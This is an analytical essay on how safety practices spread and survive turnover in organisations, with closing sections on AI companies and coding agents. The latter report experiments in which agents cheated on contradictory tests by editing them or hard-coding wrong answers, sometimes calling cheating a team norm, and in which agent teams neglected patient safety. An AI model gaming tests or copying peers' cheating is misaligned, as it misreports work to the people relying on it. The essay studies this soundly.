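The push for testing also never clearly ended. Test Certified began in 2006 and ran until 2016, when Google replaced it with another standard, Project Health. Testing may have lasted because developers had come to expect it of one another, or because the company kept asking for it. The case is also famous because it succeeded, and companies where similar enthusiasts failed have little reason to write about their attempts.

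### A trial that could settle it

No known study has shown bistability for a developer safety practice. Nobody seems to have started similar teams at different levels of adoption, withdrawn support and checked whether the levels stayed different.

A large company could test this with threat modelling, which doesn't keep going by itself once someone has set it up. The company would pick teams of ten that hardly use the practice and rarely review other teams' code, and train zero, one, two, four or six randomly chosen people in each. For six months, the trained developers would get two hours a week for threat modelling. The company would then end this support everywhere on the same day and follow the teams for another 18 months, without changing any rules or tools.

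The table shows how many of the ten developers would still use the practice under three simple assumptions. In the first column of results, one developer in ten uses it whatever the others do. In the second, it spreads by simple contagion and settles at half the team. In the third, each developer uses it only if at least three colleagues do.

| People trained | No influence | One stable level | Two stable levels |
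|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Small teams are unpredictable, so a real critical mass would appear as a change in how likely teams are to end at the high level. Suppose 20% of teams with two trained people end there, and 60% of teams with four do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 23 teams in each group. With five groups and ten developers per team, that comes to 115 teams and 1,150 developers.

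The company should count untrained developers separately, because if only the trained ones keep up the practice, personal habit is enough to explain why it lasts. It should also look at each team's final number of adopters, not just the averages. If there are two stable levels, most teams should end near zero or near ten, with few in the middle, whereas a steady rise in adoption with each extra person trained would suggest influence without a tipping point. If the low teams are still gaining adopters after 18 months, the gap may only be temporary, because in the two-stage model teams heading for the same level can stay far apart for years.

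## What staff turnover does to a practice

Staff turnover can weaken a safety practice or strengthen it. When developers who follow the practice leave, their colleagues have to persuade the newcomers to adopt it. But the people who leave may be the ones who resisted the practice, and the newcomers may already use it.

Write h for the share of joiners who already use the practice and ℓ for the share of leavers who do. Before anyone influences anyone else, turnover changes the share of adopters each year by

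μ(h − ℓ).

The same turnover rate can raise or lower the number of people using a practice, depending on who leaves. Suppose a company of 100 people has 60 adopters and replaces 20 people a year, and five of the 20 joiners use the practice. If the leavers are typical, 12 of them are adopters, and the number of adopters falls to 53. If the leavers are mostly people who disliked the practice, and only four are adopters, the number rises to 61.

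Katriel's two-stage model assumes that no joiner uses the practice and that leavers are as likely to use it as anyone else, so turnover always removes adopters. In the trained-joiner calculation, however, a few exceptions were enough to change the long-run level of use. Two older models of organisations rest on different assumptions about newcomers and lead to more favourable conclusions about turnover.

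### Newcomers who think differently

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organisation of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 features of the world. A person can be right, wrong or undecided about each feature. The organisation also has a set of official beliefs, which March calls its code, though "rulebook" is clearer when discussing software.

In each round, members replace some of their own beliefs with the rulebook's, and the organisation revises the rulebook towards the majority view among members who are right about more things than the rulebook is. If nobody leaves, everyone eventually agrees with the rulebook, including its mistakes, and learning stops.

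In March's model, turnover preserves some disagreement because each newcomer arrives with random beliefs. Suppose the rulebook is right about 24 of the 30 features, and members adopt its view on 90% of their disagreements each round. A newcomer starts out right about only ten features on average, but after one round she has about a 4% chance of being right about more features than the rulebook is. This happens when she has kept a correct belief that the rulebook lacks and dropped most of her mistakes. If five of the 50 members are new each round, one such person appears about every five rounds.

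In March's simulations, moderate turnover improved the rulebook when members absorbed it quickly. When they absorbed it slowly, turnover made the rulebook worse, because members already disagreed a lot and some left before the organisation had used what they knew. March also simulated a world in which each feature had a 2% chance of reversing in any round. Without turnover, the rulebook improved for a while and then became no better than guesswork, but with 10% turnover per round it stayed moderately accurate.

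But the average member knew less when turnover was higher, so March's result is compatible with Katriel's. Turnover could reduce the number of developers who do threat modelling well and still make the company more likely to discover a better way to do it, which matters if attackers keep changing their methods.

The weak point in March's argument, when applied to safety practices, is its assumption that the organisation can tell who is right and learn from them. Nobody sees the accidents that a good practice prevents, so a newcomer with a better method may have no way to prove that it is better.

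Part of this result holds in later models. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* adds several features of real organisations to March's simulation and still reports that low turnover helps and offsets some of the harm from overly strong socialisation. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let people learn directly from one another and include knowledge that nobody can write down. Threat modelling probably involves a good deal of such knowledge. After an expert leaves, the rulebook still contains her list of questions, but not her sense of which answers are suspicious.

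### Newcomers who fit in

March warned that turnover would bring much less new thinking if the organisation hired people who already agreed with its rulebook. The sociologists J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll explored this kind of hiring in *Keeping the Faith* (1991), a simulation of how organisations pass on their culture. The model includes growth, selective hiring, socialisation and turnover, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006), which describes a version they later applied to mergers. In their simulations, a culture can settle at a stable level while members come and go.

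A simplified version shows why. Write C for how closely the average member follows the culture the company wants, from 0 to 1, and k for how closely newcomers follow it when they arrive. If socialisation closes the remaining gap at rate s, then

C′ = s(1 − C) + μ(k − C),

and the culture settles at

C = (s + μk)/(s + μ).

With s at 1 per year and k at 0.5, C settles at 0.90 if people stay four years on average. Halving the average stay to two years lowers C only to 0.83. If the company also hires more selectively, raising k to 0.8, C settles at 0.93, higher than before turnover doubled.

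Higher turnover speeds up recovery from a shock. If a bad year lowers C, C regains half the loss in about 6.7 months when people stay four years and 5.5 months when they stay two, because those who picked up bad habits leave sooner.

This stability depends on who socialises newcomers. In the simplified version, the company does it through training and rules, at the same rate no matter how few staff follow the practice. If newcomers instead learn only from colleagues who use the practice, socialisation weakens as adoption falls, and the practice can die out as it does in the contagion models. Careless habits can also survive years of turnover if a company hires people who like to release quickly and teaches them to ignore scanner warnings.

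| Model | Newcomers | Effect of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Katriel | Have never heard of the practice | Reduces adoption and can end it |
| March | Hold random beliefs | Lowers average knowledge, but can improve the rulebook |
| Harrison and Carroll | Are selected and trained to fit | Leaves the culture largely stable |

A software company could fit all three rows at once. Its new hires may never have heard of threat modelling, may disagree about which scanner is best, and may have been chosen partly because they take code review for granted.

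### A safety campaign in Chile

The largest study of turnover and safety practices is about workplace accidents, not software. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports a randomised experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized Chilean firms in 2013. The researchers worked with the country's largest occupational-safety organisation. They randomly chose about 5,000 of the firms and posted each manager a letter and 20 pamphlets to share with workers. The pamphlets described safety as everybody's job, named up to three of the firm's main risks and listed where workers could find advice and training.

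A follow-up survey suggested that at least 37% of managers handed out the pamphlets. Over the next 12 months, firms in the pamphlet group took roughly a quarter more safety courses than the others and had 0.006 fewer accidents per worker. The average in the year before the campaign was 0.048 accidents per worker.

The researchers then divided the firms by monthly staff turnover during the year before the campaign. The campaign reduced accidents by 0.015 per worker in firms with turnover below the median of 5%, which is nearly a third of the earlier average for all firms. It had no detectable effect in firms with higher turnover. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so it is fairly convincing, even though the researchers call the analysis exploratory and tried several other ways of dividing the firms.

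At a monthly turnover rate of 5%, workers stay 20 months on average, so a "low-turnover" firm could still replace half its workers in a year. Because the researchers split the firms at the median, the result doesn't show that anything special happens at 5%.

The campaign was randomised, but turnover was not. Firms that lose many workers may be badly managed or depend on seasonal labour, and either could make a safety campaign fail. The researchers found consistent results when they used the turnover of other firms in the same sector and region instead of each firm's own. That makes bad management at individual firms a less likely explanation, but differences between sectors could still explain the results. The campaign also worked better in firms with fewer workers per supervisor and in markets with fewer competitors. The researchers tested these features separately, so one of them could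 account for the apparent effect of turnover.

It is also unclear how turnover would have weakened the campaign. Trained workers may have left, as the contagion models assume. The researchers favour the explanation that turnover prevents adoption in the first place, because managers see little point in training people who will soon leave, and workers see little point in learning the procedures of a firm they expect to leave. The study compared accidents at high- and low-turnover firms, which can't separate the two explanations. If training had risen equally in both groups but accidents had fallen only at the low-turnover firms, the loss of trained workers would be the more likely cause.

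### New practices in mental health care

Research on mental health care comes closer to measuring whether people keep up a practice. In *The role of staff turnover in the implementation of evidence-based practices*, Woltmann, Whitley and colleagues (2008) followed 42 American teams as each introduced one of five treatment methods. Over 24 months, departures averaged 81% of a team's original positions, which corresponds to an average stay of about two and a half years.

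Trained raters scored how faithfully each team followed its method, from 1 to 5. Teams with higher turnover had lower scores, but the relationship was modest. An extra 46 percentage points of turnover (one standard deviation) was associated with a score about 0.23 points lower. Turnover, initial score and team size together explained only about 14% of the variation in scores.

This score may understate the damage, because teams short of trained staff often protected the quality of the treatment by giving it to fewer clients. Teams with higher turnover tended to give the treatment to a smaller share of eligible clients, but the trend was not statistically significant, and only 31 teams had the necessary data. A software company could similarly produce excellent threat models for two products and none for the rest.

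Thirty of the 42 teams said that turnover had affected the new practice. Sixteen described the effect as harmful, two as mixed and 12 as mainly helpful. In the helpful cases, the team had usually lost people who did not suit the new method, which gave managers a chance to change how they hired and trained. Managers may describe resignations too favorably, but the 12 accounts are at least consistent with a value of ℓ below the average level of adoption.

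Teams with higher turnover were also more likely to think it an important factor. None of the five teams with turnover below 33% thought so, compared with 14 of the 19 teams between 33% and 100%, and 16 of the 18 above 100%.

The new practice itself also caused some of the turnover, as some staff left because they did not want to change how they worked. A well-run introduction might instead reduce turnover. Aarons, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2009), in *The impact of evidence-based practice implementation and fidelity monitoring on staff turnover*, reported evidence that introducing a practice in children's services and regularly checking how staff carried it out helped to keep them. Good management could therefore produce both low turnover and faithful use, even if neither caused the other.

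### Who leaves

An average turnover rate counts every departure equally, but the contagion models imply that a few departures can matter far more than the rest, and that the timing of departures also matters.

In the earlier example of two teams of ten, three ties among four people (a1, a2, b1 and b2) were enough to carry scanning from team A to team B. Suppose one person leaves before scanning has spread, and the replacement has no contacts in the other team. Turnover is 5% whoever leaves, but team B ends up with at most one adopter if it is one of those four, while all ten members still adopt if it is any of the other 16. Once everyone in both teams scans, the company can lose any one of the 20 without losing the practice, because the newcomer will have plenty of colleagues who scan.

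Losing an early adopter can stop the next practice from spreading even when existing practices continue, so a company that looks only at existing practices would miss the loss. In the team of 20, two developers start scanning without waiting for anyone, and three more follow. If one of the first two then leaves, the other four keep scanning, since each of the three followers still sees three colleagues who do. But if people's thresholds for the next practice are the same, and the replacement won't start without waiting for others, only one developer will try it and the rest will keep waiting.

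*A Prospective Examination of Clinician and Supervisor Turnover* studied staff in an urban mental health system that was introducing new practices. People who were more open to new practices were more likely to stay, which should help a practice survive. But people who received more professional recognition were more likely to leave, perhaps because they had better offers elsewhere. If colleagues copy the people they respect most, losing those people could harm a practice more than losing the same number of other staff.

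Losing a supervisor may be especially damaging to a practice. Hunter, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting evidence-based treatment sustainment*, studied 76 organisations that had received three years of federal support to deliver a therapy for adolescents with drug or alcohol problems. After the support ended, the organisations kept up, on average, about half of the therapy's ten core elements, and supervisor turnover was among the factors most closely related to how much they kept. Part of this relationship is built into the measure, because six of the ten elements concern supervision or the training that supervisors provide. A supervisor's departure can therefore lower the score even if the therapists carry on as before.

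A practice can depend on someone who isn't senior. In interviews for *Factors influencing the long-term sustainment of quality improvements*, staff at addiction-treatment agencies said that improvements were particularly difficult to keep up after their data analyst left. One agency that used to get frequent figures now got them monthly, quarterly or annually, which was too slow to guide rapid changes. In software, the equivalent might be the engineer who keeps a scanner's settings up to date. When she leaves, false alarms accumulate and developers stop reading the warnings, without ever deciding to abandon scanning.

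At six of the agencies, nobody who had taken part in the original project still worked there, and all six had failed to sustain the improvements. This suggests that turnover may undermine a practice, but financial trouble could also cause an agency to lose both its staff and its improvements.

Losing all its core developers endangers an open-source project, but many projects survive it. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. In 315 of them, all the core developers had left at some point. New core developers took over 128 of those projects, or 41%, and kept them going. The study doesn't show whether the new developers kept their predecessors' security habits. They would inherit a scanner that runs automatically from the repository, but they would have to learn threat modelling themselves.

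### Training the replacements

The harm from a departure also depends on how quickly the replacement learns the practice. *Predictors of the sustainability for an evidence-based eating disorder prevention program* covers an extreme case of turnover, a programme delivered by college students, who inevitably graduate. It cites evidence that later generations of staff, trained inside an organisation, can follow a practice about as faithfully as staff trained by the practice's developers. But programme leaders interviewed for *Mixed-method analysis of program leader perspectives on the sustainment* said that practices were hard to keep up unless the organisation had prepared its own trainers.

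Repeated training is expensive. *Using Survival Analysis to Understand Patterns of Sustainment within a System-Driven Implementation* cites figures from ten mental health agencies, where staff training made up 24% of the cost of introducing one therapy. If an agency replaced 40% of its staff each year and paid the same amount to train each newcomer, it would spend nearly 10% of the original cost annually. *If you build it, they will stay!* argues for spending on staff retention instead, on the grounds that high turnover threatens everything else an organisation invests in a new practice.

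A software company can add a scanner to the standard build for much less than it would cost to persuade every experienced developer to stay. It has fewer alternatives to retaining staff when a practice depends on judgement, as threat modelling does, and it would be safer with two people who can teach that practice than with one.

### The records a company would need

None of this evidence shows what happens to a software safety practice when the developers who use it leave. A company could find out by linking records that it probably keeps separately.

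Joining and leaving dates would give the turnover rate for each team. The company would also need to ask new hires which practices they had used before, which determines h, and record whether each leaver was still using the practice, which determines ℓ. Transfers need their own category because a developer who moves to another team may take a practice there rather than out of the company. Transfers made up 29% of the departures from the mental health teams.

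The company could use code-review logs to see who worked with whom, and so which departed developers had connected two teams. To measure continued use of the practice, it would have to follow the remaining developers for at least a year. It should count newcomers separately, because the total number of users on a team can hold steady while veterans keep using the practice and no newcomer adopts it.

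The hardest problem in measuring the effect of turnover would be that people leave for reasons connected with the practice. Someone who hates security reviews may resign because of them, and a failing team may lose its staff and its standards together. Parental leave is more useful to study because its timing usually has little to do with how a team writes software. The company could compare teams in which an adopter went on leave with similar teams in which a non-adopter did. If 80% of teams normally kept up a practice and an adopter's absence reduced that to 60%, the company would need about 80 absences of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer absences would involve someone who was the only link between two teams, so even a large company might need several years of records to measure the effect of the departures that the models predict will matter most.

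## Safety practices at AI companies and among coding agents

AI companies use the term "responsible AI" for much of their work on preventing harm, such as testing models for bias, explaining their outputs and documenting their development. Most research on how these practices spread inside companies relies on interviews. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can describe the obstacles people face, but can rarely show whether anybody adopted a practice because a colleague had.

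### From volunteers to official procedures

In late 2019, responsible AI often depended on a few people who chose to work on it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted only under outside pressure, especially bad publicity. Several companies set up full-time teams only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

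In Granovetter's terms, these volunteers had thresholds close to zero. The changes that followed look more like rule-making than contagion. According to Deng and colleagues, studies since 2023 describe official roles, internal audits and regular procedures for fairness testing, which checks whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. In earlier studies, developers sometimes discovered such problems by chance.

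The rules may have grown out of earlier adoption by individuals. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, about 80% of survey respondents reported at least one responsible-AI practice, such as taking training (42.6%) or asking about the limitations of data or models (38.3%). Some of their organisations later made such practices official by providing evaluation tools that teams were expected to use, or by arranging reviews with outside teams. In a survey taken after that point, adoption that individuals had started would appear to result from the rule.

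Practitioners usually mention institutions when they explain how they became aware of responsible AI. Deng and colleagues found that those in the United States and Britain often pointed to company policies and public debate, while Europeans frequently cited EU rules such as the GDPR data-protection law. This favours the organisational view, although people may remember a policy announcement more easily than a colleague's gradual influence. Awareness also doesn't always lead to adoption. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

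*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals in the United States, who had little authority over products. They made progress by presenting their work as preparation for regulation or as quality control, and by building it into release procedures and reusable tools. Concerns that fitted neither description were harder to act on. This suggests that the practices easiest to justify to a product manager may be the ones that spread, regardless of who else has adopted them.

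*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports that ethics workers spent more time with product teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. Receptive teams therefore got the most exposure, so exposure and adoption would be correlated even if the ethics workers persuaded nobody. That correlation would mislead anyone trying to measure contagion among these teams.

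Interviews with enthusiasts also provide little evidence about everyone else. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) calls the others "non-champions" and notes that methods for supporting champions may not work for them. Ali and colleagues interviewed one such person, a director at a large technology company, who had never felt a need to consult its fairness team, although critics had repeatedly accused his part of the company of racial bias in its algorithms.

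### Reorganisations and departures

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Several complained about frequent reorganisations. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, since most had to persuade product teams and could not give them orders.

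A reorganisation can do the same damage as resignations without affecting the turnover rate. If the only two people who connect a safety team with a product team both move to other projects, the practice can no longer spread between the teams, even though nobody has left the company. To learn how turnover affects its safety practices, a company would therefore have to count broken working relationships as well as departures.

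Some people leave because of the work. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had started his previous company's AI ethics initiatives. He left because he expected to be the one to discover any serious problem close to a launch, and he would have had no protection if he reported it. Some of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed also left their organisations within about a year of the interviews, but they don't report how many left or why.

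The best-known departures are from OpenAI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) names Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders among the safety and governance researchers who left leading laboratories between 2024 and 2026. The paper gives no turnover rate, and a rate can't be calculated from a list of well-known names without the team sizes. Ten resignations a year would mean an average stay of three years on a team of 30, but 30 years on a team of 300. The list also leaves out people who left quietly and those who replaced them.

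Employees who leave a company may carry their safety practices to another. Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving. If he took his ways of working with him, OpenAI lost an adopter and Anthropic gained one. Turnover could then weaken a practice at one company but help it spread to others.

### Model cards

A model card is a short document that describes what an AI model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2018. According to Deng and colleagues, studies of companies between 2018 and 2022 often found no documentation of responsible-AI work. More recent studies report wider use of model cards, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets.

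In the largest count, published in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The sections that matter most for safety were therefore among those most often missing, so developers were again complying in form without making full use of the practice.

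Legal requirements do little to explain this early growth, since the EU's documentation duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, years after tens of thousands of model cards had appeared. Developers may have followed their peers, because anyone who downloads a model can see its card and copy the layout. But they may also have written cards because Hugging Face displays the card as a model's front page, where a missing one is obvious. The number of cards is consistent with both explanations. Researchers could help distinguish them by checking whether developers wrote their first card soon after using or adapting a model that had one.

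### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's plan for which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. The main dates in the adoption of these frameworks can help compare the influence of peer example, public commitments and law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
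| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks by the next summit |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish theirs, in the month of the Paris summit |
| January 2026 | A California law requiring large developers to publish frameworks takes effect |

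Peer influence could explain the first three safety policies, which appeared over eight months at companies that compete for the same researchers. But governments were also asking leading developers for such policies before the first AI summit, in November 2023, so the three companies may have been responding to the same request.

The promise companies made in Seoul best explains why the next group published frameworks. Three large companies published in the same month, which a shared deadline would produce but nothing in a contagion model would. Peer example may still have influenced the promise, which asked companies to do roughly what three of them had already done. California's law came too late to have caused these publications directly, though some companies may have expected regulation. Its main effect could be to stop companies from withdrawing their frameworks.

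A joint promise also addresses the disadvantage of acting alone, which kept Schelling's hockey players from wearing helmets. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a laboratory is at a disadvantage if it alone adopts demanding research standards. He proposes that conferences, funders and regulators require the standards of everyone. None of the ten alignment papers in his pilot check cited an independent test of its main claim. That is consistent with his argument, but he chose and coded the papers himself, and a shortage of people able to run such tests would produce the same result.

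Publishing a framework is also much easier than following one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chip company NVIDIA 75% for having a strong risk culture, and quoted its framework's description of model reviews and interviews with engineers. A score based on such passages measures what a company says it does. Measuring sustained use would require checking whether the reviews took place and whether they ever delayed a release.

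Frameworks can also spread weaker standards. The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would do so only under certain conditions, including that its own safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Even so, the clause makes one company's precautions depend partly on another's, as in a threshold model. If several companies had similar clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their rules.

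### How shortcuts become normal

A company can also gradually abandon a practice without copying anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the concept of normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before the last launch, engineers who warned about the cold were expected to prove that flying was unsafe.

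Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms make AI companies vulnerable to the same process. Competition makes safety work look like delay. Each release that causes no disaster makes the next one seem safe. Safety staff may know things that never reach the people who decide. Outside oversight is weak because the companies largely write and enforce their own rules.

The second mechanism is easy to underestimate. Suppose that skipping a test carries a 1% chance of a serious accident at each release. A company that skips it for 50 releases has a 61% chance of seeing no accident. Its staff could then cite 50 apparent successes against anyone who wanted the test back, even though the risk at each release had not changed.

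The argument is persuasive as a warning, but the evidence that this is already happening at AI companies is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues base their account on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which they chose partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All three ended in disaster, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies under similar pressure correct themselves. The AI evidence consists mainly of researchers' departures, revised safety policies and models that behave badly despite passing tests. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the same evidence could come from companies learning from experience.

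They also suggest a way to tell whether companies are learning or getting used to shortcuts. If companies are learning, changes to their safety frameworks should follow new findings about risk. If shortcuts are becoming normal, the rules should become looser after competitors' releases. Companies publish many of these revisions, so researchers could date each one and have people who don't know the dates judge whether it tightened or loosened the rules.

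### What adoption means for a coding agent

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so it matters whether they follow safety practices too. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files and run tests. It may not remember one job when it starts the next, unless somebody saves notes for it or changes its instructions. For an agent, initial use of a practice could mean running a security scan once, and sustained use would mean that it, or a fresh copy of it, also runs the scan on later jobs without a new reminder.

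This makes an agent like an employee who leaves after every task. In the simplified model of organisational culture used earlier, suppose that a new agent replaces the old one after each job (μ = 1 per job) and learns slowly from those around it (s = 0.1). If new agents arrive with a starting level k of 0.2, the culture settles at 0.27. If better starting instructions raise k to 0.9, it settles at 0.91. Under these assumptions, an agent's starting instructions affect the culture far more than what it later learns from others.

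Some agents do pick things up within a single job, however, and three experiments from late 2026 examined how.

### A teammate that admits to cheating

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave coding tasks to 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model. Every task came with five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. For example, one task was to identify leap years, but one of the tests counted 1900 as a leap year. An agent could therefore pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the test or by writing code that gave the wrong answer just for that case.

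A fourth team member followed a script. In some teams it posted that it had cheated and that everyone did so with such tests. In others it posted that it had followed the specification, left the test failing and explained why. In the rest it said nothing. Ozer and colleagues assigned these conditions at random, which removes the homophily problem that affects most studies of human developers. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

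| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0 | 78.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.3 | 100 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All models | 55.7 | 62.9 | 66.2 |

Both overall effects were statistically significant, but they came largely from one model, DeepSeek, so they don't show that AI agents in general copy their peers. With 420 agents in each condition, the cheating teammate led to 14 more cases of cheating than the silent one, and DeepSeek accounted for a net 12 of them. The honest teammate led to 30 fewer cases than the silent one, 20 of them from DeepSeek.

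Timing explains part of the difference between models. The scripted message from a teammate appeared only after every agent had run its tests once. By then, 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the expected wrong answer into their code. None of them went on to read the message, which came too late to affect that decision. The Claude agents nearly all read it and still didn't cheat.

The cheating teammate also gave other agents an excuse to cheat. Of the agents that cheated after its message, 13.7% described cheating as normal in their own words, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated with a silent teammate. Some agents called cheating "the team norm" after a single message from one teammate about what others did, whereas normalisation at NASA took years of flights without a disaster.

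Each team had only one scripted member, so the experiment can't show whether a second example would have added more than the first, as complex contagion requires. It does show that one example can be enough for some models. An honest example may also work less reliably than the main result suggests. In 60 further teams that mixed models from different companies, 65% of agents cheated with an honest teammate and 60% with a silent one, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

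### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

The second experiment concerned the danger that each agent leaves safety to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

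Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them had sepsis, the agents couldn't both stay within budget and treat every sepsis case. The safety score, the share of sepsis cases caught, therefore mainly reflected which goal the agents put first. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five points or less for the remaining two.

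Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the teams. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't work either. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Adding a written safety specification for the whole team was the most reliable method. The table shows the estimated gain in safety score over the ordinary team, averaged across the five models.

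| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 |

The last safety score is higher than the single agent's, but catching more cases meant treating more patients and spending more.

The ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's, which seems to have worked by making agents more cautious. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the benefit itself, because the Claude model that identified the behaviours from the transcripts already had each run's result, although it had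 to support its judgements with quotations.

This is the reverse of a threshold effect, because the presence of other agents made each one less likely to act.

The result may also have a lesson for human teams, because the safety lead had authority over the product as well as responsibility, and the ethics workers whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had little such authority. But the agents were all Claude models and had no careers to protect. In a second task, a news recommender, the lead and the document each helped inconsistently on their own, while the combination worked well with four of the five models.

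### Beliefs in clustered networks

The third experiment tested directly for complex contagion. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked small language models whether they accepted claims such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston. Each prompt stated how many of the agent's ten peers had accepted the claim. The chance of acceptance stayed low until enough peers had accepted, then rose steeply, as in a threshold model.

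They then placed 30 agents in networks where each agent responded to the share of its neighbours that believed the claim. An average of 67% of agents came to believe it in clustered networks, compared with 43% in nearly random networks with the same average number of ties. The figures were 83% and 65% with a second model, and 62% and 48% for claims about commuting times. Centola's experiment with health forums also found wider spread in clustered networks.

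Near the point where a claim either took off or failed, identical conditions sometimes led to widespread belief and sometimes to very little. Banerjee and Moghaddas also added agents that never gave up the belief, then gradually removed them. Once the whole group believed the claim, it kept believing after these agents were gone. This effect, called hysteresis, was strongest for the least plausible claim.

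The main weakness is that the researchers partly wrote the threshold into the agents. In the standard prompt, they told each agent that it tended to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, unless the claim was clearly false, so it is less surprising that the agents' behaviour showed a threshold. The comparison of networks still shows what such agents do together, but it doesn't show that agents without that instruction would behave the same way. Accepting a forecast also takes no extra work, whereas running a security scan takes time and may delay the job.

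### Influence from peers and instructions from above

In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment, changing the instructions had a larger effect than changing the network. Agents described as trusting by nature accepted even an implausible claim after one peer had, while those described as highly sceptical accepted no claim, however many peers had accepted it. A company that controls its agents' instructions can therefore set their thresholds, which it can't do with its staff.

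A company can also set a practice for all its coding agents at once. Getting human developers to report faulty tests might take months of training and persuasion, but a company can add a sentence to its agents' standard instructions, and every new job will start with it. If agents reliably followed that sentence, contagion would hardly matter, and adoption would depend on whoever wrote the instructions.

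The experiments give reasons to doubt that they would. Ozer and colleagues told every agent not to discuss its task, and only 60 of the 1,260 agents did. But the agents were also told not to change the tests and that their work would be accepted only if all the tests passed, and most found a way to cheat. Half of the teams were told that a human auditor read their chat, and 6.3% of the agents in those teams discussed their tasks, compared with 3.2% in the other teams. In many of their messages, these agents reported the faulty test, sometimes to the team leader, so they may have treated the auditor as someone who could help. In the sepsis task, making every agent responsible worked less well than making one responsible.

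None of these experiments compared a teammate's example with a clear instruction to do the same thing. Ozer and colleagues' tasks would suit such a test. Some teams would be told to leave a contradictory test failing and report it, some would work with an honest teammate who does this, and some would have both. Fresh agents would then repeat the tasks without the teammate. If cheating returned to its old level, the effect of the teammate's example would have lasted only for the job they shared.

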